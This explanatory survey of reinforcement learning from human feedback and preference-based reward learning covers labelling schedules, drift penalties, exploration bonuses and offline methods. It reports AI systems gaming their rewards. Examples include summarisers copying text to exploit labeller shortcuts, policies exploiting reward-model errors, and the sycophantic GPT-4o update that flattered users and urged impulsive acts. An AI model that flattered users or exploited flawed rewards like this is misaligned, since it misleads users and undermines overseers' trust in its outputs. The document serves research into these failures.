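The scheme depends on judging being easier than doing at every level, and on the list of things to check being complete. If no helper looks for contradictions in the plot, the writing agent has no reason to avoid them. As one example of judging being easier than doing, Leike and colleagues give academic research, where they say that assessing a result is often much easier than producing it and that peer reviewers do it routinely. The trials with planted errors weaken that example, because reviewers miss most of the errors, even though they assess papers much faster than authors produce them.

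Leike and colleagues also name the accumulation of errors as an open question. A helper that learned from slightly wrong answers gives slightly wrong help, and the next agent learns from judgements based on that help. Leike and colleagues suggest training some agents to look for the mistakes of others, but stress that the approach may not succeed. Recchia and colleagues' online-search study tested a simple form of such help. GPT-4, with no special training for the task, guided half of the participants through checking its own answers, and this brought no overall advantage. A separate model trained for the task might do better.

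## Asking people while a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers who train one on human feedback treat it as a policy. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and a whole response is the trajectory. A query is a *prompt*, such as a question or an article to summarise, and two responses to it. The person picks the better response, and the reward model learns from these choices to score whole responses.

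Reading takes longer than watching two short clips. Someone choosing among four short summaries of a 500-token article may need to read about 800 tokens (roughly 600 words), which takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute. At that rate, 60,000 choices would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Projects of this size spread the work over many people, often through labelling companies that recruit them, check their answers and keep them supplied with questions. People can then answer during training only if this whole operation keeps up with the computers training the model.

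### Questions on a schedule

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In two of the tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book, either in a positive and happy way or in a vividly descriptive way. The other two tasks were summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts.

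Labellers from the company Scale AI picked the best of four responses, because someone who has already read the prompt can judge two more responses cheaply. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the probability that a labeller picks the first of the four is

P = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with four competitors in place of two.

The researchers compared two ways of collecting the answers, which they call labels. In the offline version, people judged only responses from the original model, and all the labels came in before policy training. In the online version, people also judged responses from the current policy while it trained. A run consisted of 2 million responses, and before response n the program required this many labels:

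labels needed = N₀ + (N − N₀) × (1 − (1 − n / 2,000,000)²)

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training and N is the total. Halfway through the run, the last factor is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so three quarters of the extra labels had to be collected by then. For example, with 10,000 labels at the start and 60,000 in all, the program would need 19,500 labels a tenth of the way through the run and 47,500 halfway through.

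If the labellers fell behind this schedule, training paused until they caught up. The program kept at least 1,000 queries waiting so that they wouldn't run out of work. It refitted the reward model from scratch 19 times, with the same number of new labels between refits, so about three quarters of the refits came in the first half of the run.

### A penalty for drifting

A robot starts with a useless policy, but a language model starts with one that already writes fairly natural text. Ziegler and colleagues protected this ability by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the policy drifted from the original model. The policy trained on

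R = r − β ln(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets how strict the penalty is. They scaled r so that its standard deviation over the original model's responses was 1. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.1, which they used for news summaries, the response loses 0.23 points of reward. With β at 0.03, which they used for Reddit, it loses 0.07. Averaged over the policy's responses, ln(π / ρ) is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence.

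The best possible policy under this reward has a simple form. It gives each response a probability proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β)

If β is 1 and the reward model scores one response a point above another, the policy multiplies the original model's odds of the first over the second by about 2.7. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000, so the reward model has far more influence. But a response that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

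The penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the policy near responses like those people have judged. It also preserves some variety in the responses and, on the style tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic. In a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model trained without the penalty produced strings of repeated words. Tien and colleagues had no success with a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour in their robot experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that a language model's familiar behaviour includes much good behaviour.

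### Where fresh labels helped

To compare the two versions, Ziegler and colleagues asked three labellers about each of 1,024 prompts and counted the majority's choice.

| Task | Labels for each version | Online version preferred | Offline version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
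| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Collecting new labels during training made no real difference on the style tasks but helped with summaries, and the offline version's summaries were often inaccurate. The paper's introduction gives 71 percent for the Reddit posts. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because results vary a lot between training runs and the researchers could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers. On Reddit, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 online labels to one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time. Unless the extra labels made the model worse, chance alone can apparently move these figures by ten points.

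Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may not need online labels because they need so few labels of any kind. Models trained with 20,000 labels did no better than models trained with 5,000. If they are right, the first of the four premises behind the case for a teacher who stays would matter little here, because the early answers would be enough to determine what counts as cheerful prose in anything the policy can write under the penalty.

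The labellers' preferences didn't match the researchers' idea of a good summary, however. The summarising models had become what the researchers call "smart copiers", which skipped greetings and introductions and then copied whole sentences from the text, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96 to 4 on Reddit and 84 to 16 on news. But the labellers liked a program that copied the first three sentences even better.

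Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the original model. But they suspect labellers checked for copying because it is a quick way to check accuracy. The policy learned these labellers' preferences from the online labels, including any effect of this shortcut, and the same pool of labellers then judged the results.

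### Why OpenAI stopped doing it this way

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that online labels were necessary for the best summaries, but they planned to stop collecting them this way. One problem was that the software ran labelling, reward model fitting and policy training all at once, and a fault in any of them stopped the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find a fault, then switch back.

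Checking the labellers was even harder. Scale mixed test questions with known answers into each labeller's work and dropped people who did badly. In the online version, the reward model could train on a poor labeller's answers before Scale noticed. The test questions also used responses from the original model, so labellers could tell them apart from the other questions as the policy changed. The researchers often discovered a decline in quality only after a run had finished.

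The questions were also hard. Two of the researchers picked the same response about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and a researcher and a hired labeller agreed only about 40 percent of the time. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted during training as labellers got used to the changing policy, much as the people who trained a virtual dog judged each step against its usual behaviour.

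One accident shows that a person who answers every question may still have no control over training. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to produce cheerful text. The error also altered the drift penalty in a way that kept the text natural, so the model learned to write fluently whatever the labellers liked least. The labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, and soon the model wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. Because the sign was reversed, their correct answers made the model worse. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had ended. They suggest letting every labeller halt training, just as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop the line.

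As a compromise, the researchers proposed collecting labels in batches. People judge a large batch of responses from the original model, and the researchers fit a reward model to these judgments and freeze it while the policy trains. Then people judge a batch from the new policy, and the cycle repeats. A batch can take days, which leaves time to check the work, and the researchers can repair one part of the system without running the others.

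### Large batches and weekly rounds

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, a follow-up from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) adopted this plan for Reddit posts, alternating between sending labellers large batches of comparisons and retraining their models on all the answers so far. They also gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and regularly commented on their work. Labellers now had only two summaries to choose between, and they agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time.

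The resulting models no longer relied on copying. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times that size trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 percent. But Stiennon and colleagues also used much larger models than Ziegler and colleagues and changed the algorithm, so the improvement can't be attributed only to collecting labels in batches. The results do show that a policy can learn to write good summaries without new labels arriving during its training. Stiennon and colleagues kept the drift penalty, partly to stop the policy from writing text too unlike anything the reward model had seen.

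Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested what repeated rounds of feedback add in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked it, in their own words, for help with anything that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The person therefore wrote the prompt in each query, and the program supplied only the responses.

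A test of the reward model showed why one round might not be enough. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy on one reward model and used the other only to check it. The two gave similar average scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. The policy had begun to exploit errors that the other reward model did not share. They thought the reward models lacked examples of very good responses, because the early assistants had seldom written any.

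They also measured how far a policy has to drift from the original model to earn more reward. For much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from that model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. They explain that when a policy changes by a small amount, the reward changes in proportion to that amount, while the divergence changes in proportion to its square.

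To find better examples, they trained the best policy they could and gave it to the crowdworkers. They added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies on all of them. They did this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike, so they offered the workers several versions of the assistant at a time to keep some variety.

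The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model picked the worker's choice in 74 percent of pairs from the original assistant, 70 percent of pairs in which an earlier reward model had chosen the best of several responses, and 67 percent of pairs from the weekly rounds.

Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of human comparisons, about 44,000. The first used only comparisons of the original assistant's responses, while the second used equal parts from the original assistant, the best-of-several method and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This shows that comparisons of better responses are more useful for training than the same number of comparisons of the original assistant's responses. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weekly rounds, since a third of the mixture came from the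 best-of-several method, which needs no policy training. The workers may also have become better judges over the project.

The names for these procedures are confusing. Stiennon and colleagues call theirs "offline" and Bai and colleagues call theirs "online", but both alternate between collecting answers and training a policy on a frozen reward model, with no one answering during training. The teacher has to come back each round to answer questions about the policy from the last round, but can be away for days in between.

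### Continuous questions again

Shorter rounds should work better, because people's answers are about a more recent version of the policy. But if every round trains a new reward model and policy from scratch, ten times as many rounds need about ten times as much training. Researchers at Google DeepMind returned to continuous querying with an algorithm that slightly updates the existing models after each batch of answers.

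Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) took the first step in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They left the language model unchanged and trained only the reward model, in batches of 32 queries. For each prompt, a small model called Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and the program chose two to compare. At the end, they measured how well the reward model picked the best of 100 responses.

They tried several ways to choose the two responses. One was to pick at random, and another, which they call *infomax*, was to pick the pair on which the predictions of ten small reward networks differed most. The best method was *double Thompson sampling*. It draws one of the ten networks at random and takes the response that network scores highest among the 100, then keeps drawing until a network scores a different response highest. Each response in the query therefore might turn out to be the best.

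Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues think it kept requesting feedback on responses that the evidence already suggested were poor. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many queries to reach the level that random choice reached with 30,000.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model too, a version of Google's Gemma with 9 billion parameters. Their algorithm works through a set of 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, 64 at a time:

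1. For each prompt, the current language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in a pair the teacher would choose. The program sends the pair on which the predictions vary most.
3. The teacher answers the 64 queries, and the program adjusts the reward model slightly to fit the answers.
4. The program adjusts the language model slightly, using the updated reward model, and the next 64 prompts follow.

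Step 2 uses the same measure of disagreement that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair of answers with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the teacher's choice between those two shows what they think the right answer is.

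In step 4, the program takes two responses to a prompt, such as the ones with the highest and lowest scores. It changes the probability of each in proportion to

signal = P − ½ + ε

where P is the reward model's probability that a teacher would choose this response over the other. Without ε, a response with P at 0.7 gets a signal of 0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. The small positive number ε, which the researchers call an *affirmative nudge*, raises both signals a little. If ε were 0.05, they would be 0.25 and −0.15. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then suddenly got much worse, a problem the researchers call "tanking". Stopping early or learning more slowly avoided the collapse but gave a worse model, while the nudge avoided it without that loss.

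Ziegler and colleagues penalised drift from the original model, whereas Asghari and colleagues penalise drift from a running average of the policy's recent versions. The second penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can eventually go. Letting the policy move far would be risky with a frozen reward model, but here new answers about the current policy keep coming in.

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this algorithm matched a model trained offline on 200,000. The offline method collected all its choices about the original model's responses, fitted a reward model and then trained the policy. Online training without the algorithm's method of selecting questions also did much better than the offline method, though not as well as the full algorithm.

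A simulator, not a person, made all of these choices. It is a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It turns its scores into a probability and uses that probability to draw a choice at random. The same simulator judged the finished models, so the tenfold saving shows how quickly the algorithm learned to produce responses the simulator scores highly. The 2024 experiments also used a simulator, which was fitted to the Anthropic comparisons and built to be inconsistent. When given the same query twice, it gave the same answer only 62 percent of the time on average.

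Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes about 312 rounds of questions, and the algorithm needs each round's answers before it can continue. If people returned every batch within an hour, day and night, the run would take 13 days. The quality checks that Ziegler and colleagues struggled with would have to be done within that hour.

Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold saving, with a million online choices matching a billion offline ones. This is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

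win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^−b

to the results of each method, where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants, and extended both curves. Their data stopped at 200,000 choices, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. A small error in the fitted b for the offline method would change the projected saving enormously.

### Bonuses for responses nobody has compared

Choosing well among 16 responses helps only if at least one of them is good. An *exploration bonus* changes what the language model writes by adding a reward to the training objective for responses whose value is uncertain.

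Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the bonus from the record of past comparisons. They turn each pair of responses into a list of numbers ψ that describes how the two differ, using the internal activity of the language model. A matrix V adds up the differences in all the pairs compared so far, and the bonus for a new pair is

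b = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where γ is a scaling factor. Suppose one direction in these numbers stood for length and another for tone, and that 99 past pairs had differed by one unit in length and none in tone. With the usual starting value of 1 in each direction, V would be 100 for length and 1 for tone. A new pair that differs by one unit in length would get a bonus of γ × 0.1, and one that differs by one unit in tone would get γ × 1. The bonus thus pushes the model towards kinds of difference that nobody has judged.

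They trained a model with 8 billion parameters over three rounds, again with a reward model as the teacher. On general prompts its win rate was 92.8 percent, against 91.2 percent for the same method without a bonus and 92.4 percent for the best earlier bonus. On prompts from a narrower field, the figures were 74.1, 72.5 and 73.2 percent. These gains are smaller than those of Asghari and colleagues, but the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. In a further test on programming problems, the teacher was a set of automatic checks, and the program that passed more of them counted as the better one. The bonus raised the share of easy problems solved from 57.6 to 62.5 percent.

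A bonus can also lead to useless questions. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this with three answers, A, B and C. A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. Some earlier algorithms measure uncertainty relative to a fixed reference answer, here A. Until the teacher compares B or C with A, both are highly uncertain, so the bonus makes the policy favour them. The algorithm then asks the teacher to compare two answers from this policy, which are nearly always B and C. The teacher's choice contains no information about A, so the algorithm asks about B and C again.

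Li and Yan show that this happens with a probability of at least 16 percent and can last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible reward to β. If the ratio is 10, it can last for about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing new answers with the fixed reference doesn't solve the problem either, because when the reference is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, so the teacher's choice provides little information. Li and Yan propose comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay in a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

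Zhang and colleagues also found that the model improved less when one of the two responses came from a fixed reference, the original model, than when both came from the current model. The comparisons were easier when the original model was included.

### Users, who are always there

Once a chatbot is in use, far more people read its responses than any company could hire. They are available at all hours at no extra cost, but the company rarely asks them anything. Most of their feedback comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons they choose to click. Exceptions include the side-by-side comparisons that OpenAI sometimes shows users when it tests a new model.

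OpenAI's use of this feedback went wrong in April 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first short statement, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

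OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail a few days later. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses.

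Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering reply 1 point higher. With a weight of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on users' ratings, the honest reply leads by 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 points. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the flattering reply leads by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points, and reinforcement learning will favour it even though neither signal has changed.

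OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small trial with users also went well, but it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training, so it was unlikely to expose a fault that users like. Some expert testers whom OpenAI had asked to examine the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

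Users' clicks also have more specific biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes repeated improvements to chat models in a live product, reports on models that predict whether a user will click thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Their predictions agreed well with a reward model fitted to ordinary comparisons, but they were too easy to exploit to serve as the reward:

- Users seldom rate a clarifying question but do rate the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
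- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
- The share of positive clicks differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the predictor can do well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the response.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

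The developers kept the predictors for a smaller job, helping to rank several candidate responses. In this role, a predictor can only choose among responses the model already writes, and the model doesn't train directly on the predictor's errors.

Coding tools get more usable answers from their users. A feature of the code editor Cursor predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one key. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion it shows works much like a query, since the programmer must accept it or carry on without it. Cursor trains the feature on these decisions by online reinforcement learning and releases new versions throughout the day. For its coding agent, Composer, Cursor takes about five hours to collect users' implied feedback, update the model and test it, so nearly all the feedback is about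 the version in training.

The signal is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of it to make progress. A programmer also accepts a suggestion in less than a second, and may discover a week later that the code was wrong.

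## Using answers given before training

Brown and colleagues objected that the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues needs thousands of labels "through constant human supervision during policy learning". The contractors worked in short sittings, so the supervision was not constant, but somebody had to keep coming back. Christiano and colleagues also tried asking every question at the start, which failed, but the clips in that test all showed an untrained policy. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), the alternative from Brown and colleagues, starts from recordings of behavior that ranges from bad to mediocre.

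### Ranking a few recordings once

T-REX first fits a reward model to a ranking of the recordings, then trains a policy on that model with nobody present.

Twelve recordings form only 66 pairs, too few to train a network that works from screen images. T-REX therefore repeatedly picks two recordings at random, takes a snippet of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked recording as better. In most Atari games this gave 6,000 labelled pairs, and T-REX fitted the reward model to them with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Some labels must be wrong, because a good game contains bad moments. To limit these errors, T-REX never starts the better recording's snippet earlier in the game than the other snippet. This avoids comparing the end of a poor game with the opening of a good one, and favours reward models whose scores rise as a game progresses.

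Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings of a partly trained agent playing each of eight Atari games and ranked each game's recordings by score. They then trained a new policy on each learned reward for 50 million frames. They also repeated the experiment with rankings from crowdworkers.

| Game | Best recording | T-REX, correct ranking | Crowdworkers' accuracy | T-REX, crowdworkers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
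| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the correct ranking, the policy beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. The scores somewhat overstate typical performance, since each is the best of three training runs.

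The exception was Hero, where the policy scored nothing. The player in Hero has to find a way through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games that neither side clearly won, much like the endless rallies that Christiano and colleagues had seen. Even in the best Pong recording, the agent lost by six points, so the ranking contained little information about winning.

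In Q*bert, the learned reward poorly predicted the true score of play better than the recordings, so the policy's enormous score is not good evidence for that reward. The policy earned points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, a trick that appears in none of the recordings. In five other games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, the reward model correctly ranked play that was far better than anything in the recordings.

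Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with the method of Ibarz and colleagues. By Brown and colleagues' count, that method used 3,400 answers during training, and its expert recordings scored on average 38 times higher than those given to T-REX. In the seven games that both groups tried, T-REX scored higher in three (Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest) and lower in four. T-REX also worked on recordings of human beginners playing Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, again ranked by score. It failed in Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which, like Hero, involve mazes and competing objectives.

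### Where the ranking comes from

To test how well people rank the recordings, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with a short description of the game's goal. They collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. They dropped pairs that ended in a tie or for which most workers weren't sure, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game. The remaining answers were right for 63 to 88 percent of pairs in seven of the games and for 59 percent in Enduro.

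Even so, the policy beat the best recording in five of the eight games. In Beam Rider, more than a third of the answers were wrong, yet the policy did slightly better than one trained on the correct ranking. In the B-Pref experiments, by contrast, reversing a tenth of the answers often ruined training. A possible reason is that the crowdworkers mostly confused recordings of similar quality, which did little to hide the difference between bad and better play. In Enduro, where the workers did little better than guessing, the policy scored nothing.

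On Hopper, Brown and colleagues controlled the number of errors by swapping neighbouring recordings in the ranked list. T-REX tolerated up to about 15 percent of pairs being in the wrong order.

They also tried a ranking that requires no answers, sorting the robot recordings by when the learning agent had produced them and assuming it had improved over time. Half-Cheetah, trained from the nine worst recordings, ran a distance of 51 with this ranking and 47 with the correct one, while the best recording reached 13. On Ant, both rankings gave poor results when the recordings were better, with the new policies travelling 7 and 1 while the best recording reached 55. Sorting by time is useful only if the learner is improving at the right thing. The agent in these experiments had trained on the true reward, which isn't available when a reward has to be learned. Recordings of a person practising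 a skill would be a more realistic source.

D-REX, a later method from the same group, makes its own ranking. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's behaviour, adds more and more random actions, and assumes that each addition makes the behaviour worse. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may not hold in more complex tasks.

Of the five conditions, T-REX does not need a program that picks the items or a teacher who answers while the policy is changing. It relies instead on a ranking of recordings that differ in quality, and on the assumption that whatever separates bad play from mediocre play also separates mediocre play from good. *Imitating the Imperfect* warns that both T-REX and D-REX can fail in situations absent from the demonstrations.

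### Choosing questions from an archive

*Offline reinforcement learning* can reduce this risk. It trains a policy entirely on stored steps, and because the policy can't test unfamiliar actions, the algorithms keep it near actions that appear in the data. *TROFI* (2025) combines this approach with T-REX. It ranks some of the recordings in a dataset, fits a reward model to the ranking, uses the model to score every step in the dataset, and trains a policy on the scored data.

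Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, let the program choose the questions too. Their method, OPRL, works as follows:

1. A person compares a few random pairs of clips from the archive, and the program fits several reward networks to the answers.
2. The program looks through other pairs in the archive, asks about the one on which the networks disagree most, and refits them. It repeats this until the feedback budget runs out.
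3. It scores every recorded step with the learned reward.
4. An offline algorithm trains a policy on the scored recordings.

OPRL still needs a person to answer questions about items the program picks, but not while the policy is changing, so the person can leave before policy training starts. However, the archive has to cover the behaviour the person wants, at least in pieces. Kong and Yang's program explores until its record is broad enough, whereas OPRL has to use whatever the archive contains. The advantage of OPRL is that no robot has to carry out a risky movement just so that somebody can judge it.

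In a small maze with a million recorded steps, a policy trained with 15 answers from a synthetic teacher did nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. In a larger maze, 15 answers were too few. With 25 answers, a policy learned to reach a goal by a longer route that avoided a forbidden area.

A policy can learn a behaviour that no single recording in the archive shows in full. In an open maze, the recordings showed only trips between random points, none of them a complete lap. One of the researchers compared clips, preferring those that moved anticlockwise, and the policy learned to circle the maze indefinitely. The offline algorithm had joined together parts of the lap that occurred separately in the data. In another test, the archive held 1,000 attempts by a random controller to move a cart with a pole hinged to it. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 of 200 steps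 in these recordings, and for 111 under the learned policy.

Six people then tried the method. Each answered 100 randomly chosen questions per task, and the program picked which of these to learn from. All six taught the program the anticlockwise lap. In the larger maze, the best version of the method scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. Combining everyone's answers gave better results than using most individuals' answers. The researchers think this is because the program had more answers to choose from.

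### When the recordings do the work

High scores in offline experiments can have little to do with the teacher. Shin and colleagues trained policies on standard benchmarks after replacing the true reward with either zero at every step or the dataset's average reward. On recordings of an expert Hopper, the policy trained on the true reward scored 572, and the one trained on the average reward scored 617.

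The algorithm they used, advantage-weighted regression, explains why. It copies the recorded actions and gives each one the weight

e^(A/β)

where A is the advantage, or how much better things went after the action than the program expected, and β sets how much the difference counts. If all rewards are zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so the algorithm simply copies the recordings. If those come from an expert, it copies an expert. Even a constant reward can influence the policy when some recorded attempts end early, for the same reason as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

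Shin and colleagues therefore concentrated on tasks where the meaningless rewards lowered the policy's performance by at least 20 percent. Most of these tasks had recordings that were random or made for many different purposes, so the policy needed an accurate reward to tell useful actions from useless ones. Choosing questions by disagreement did better than choosing at random on four of the five tasks, but worse on the fifth, which involved merging traffic.

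The same problem makes it hard to compare ways of asking questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found clear differences in how well several reward models predicted preferences, but offline policies trained on these reward models performed about equally well across 12 standard tasks.

### Ten answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, reduced the budget to ten answers per task. Their criticism of OPRL is that its questions refine the reward everywhere, including for behaviour that no good policy would show. OPRIDE therefore asks about disagreements over long-term value. For each of its reward networks, it trains a value function V, which estimates the total reward to come. It then picks the pair of clips, 1 and 2, with the largest

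| (Vᵢ(1) − Vⱼ(1)) − (Vᵢ(2) − Vⱼ(2)) |

where i and j are two of the value functions. Suppose one value function gives the clips 8 and 2, and the other gives them 3 and 7. The result is |5 − (−5)| = 10, and the person's choice will count strongly against one of the two. If the first function gives 8 and 6 and the second gives 3 and 1, the result is |5 − 5| = 0. The two functions disagree about the level of reward but agree that the first clip is better by 2, so an answer would not help to choose between them.

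OPRIDE also guards against overestimating the value of behaviour when it trains the policy. At steps where its value estimates vary most, it uses a smaller discount factor, so uncertain estimates of future reward influence the policy less. A reduced factor of about 0.7 to 0.8 worked best.

On ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, OPRIDE scored about 65 on average, compared with 30 for OPRL. On six tasks in which a simulated ant has to cross a maze, the averages were 57 and 27. Information-directed reward learning, which also chooses questions by their effect on the policy, came closer to OPRIDE, averaging 57 on the robot-arm tasks and 53 on the ant tasks.

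Yang and colleagues compared these results with those from training on meaningless rewards. In the task of sweeping an object, OPRIDE scored 78.5 and training on a reward of zero scored 29.0, so the ten answers mattered. On two other tasks, the scores came almost entirely from the recordings. In the task of pushing an object, OPRIDE scored 59.1 and training on a reward of zero scored 57.5. In a football task, OPRIDE scored 45.4 and a policy trained on the *negated* true reward scored 44.0.

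Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy falls short of the best one. In essence, the bound is a sum of two parts:

shortfall ≤ a √(C / N) + b √(d / K)

Here N is the amount of recorded data, K is the number of answers, d measures how complicated the possible rewards are, and a and b stand for the remaining terms. C is the coverage coefficient, which is larger when the recordings are less informative about the behaviour of a good policy. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the second part but doesn't change the first. If the recordings don't cover what a good policy would do, no number of questions about them can make up for the gap. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves a similar guarantee for another algorithm. The error in that guarantee also grows with the square root of a coverage coefficient for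 the best policy.

OPRIDE retrains its reward networks and value functions after every answer, so the person has to wait between the ten questions. The policy itself trains only after the last answer.

### Learning the possible tasks first

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* leaves out the reward model as well as the questions during training. Its program first studies recordings that have no rewards attached and learns a whole family of policies, one for each setting of a list of numbers z. Different settings correspond to different tasks, such as walking, running or standing still. The program also learns to summarise any clip as a list of numbers b of the same length. The person's comparisons are then used only to find the right z. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

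P = e^(z·b₁) / (e^(z·b₁) + e^(z·b₂))

where z·b multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with z·b as the clip's score. Fitting z moves it towards the summaries of the preferred clips and away from the others. Since z has only a few hundred entries and the problem has no misleading local optima, this is much easier than training a new network. The full method then adjusts the summaries and policies as well, using the same answers.

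The researchers gave each method 2,000 comparisons made by a program. On four tasks with a simulated two-legged walker, their method averaged 763 points, and the best of five earlier offline methods averaged 254. On the four-legged robot, the averages were 847 and 631. When they cut the number of comparisons to 200, performance on the four-legged robot fell by about 10 percent.

The method can learn from a fixed file of old comparisons, without a teacher who stays available or a program that picks the questions. It depends on the recordings to cover the range of tasks the agent might be given. In one environment, the agent had to move a point to one of four corners. It scored 927 for the top left corner and 6 for the bottom right, which the point seldom reached in the recordings.

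### Reading preferences from a room

Even a ranking given once requires someone to look at recordings. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) propose inferring preferences from the initial state of a robot's environment, which requires no answers. People have usually lived or worked there before the robot arrives, so the way they have left it reflects what they want.

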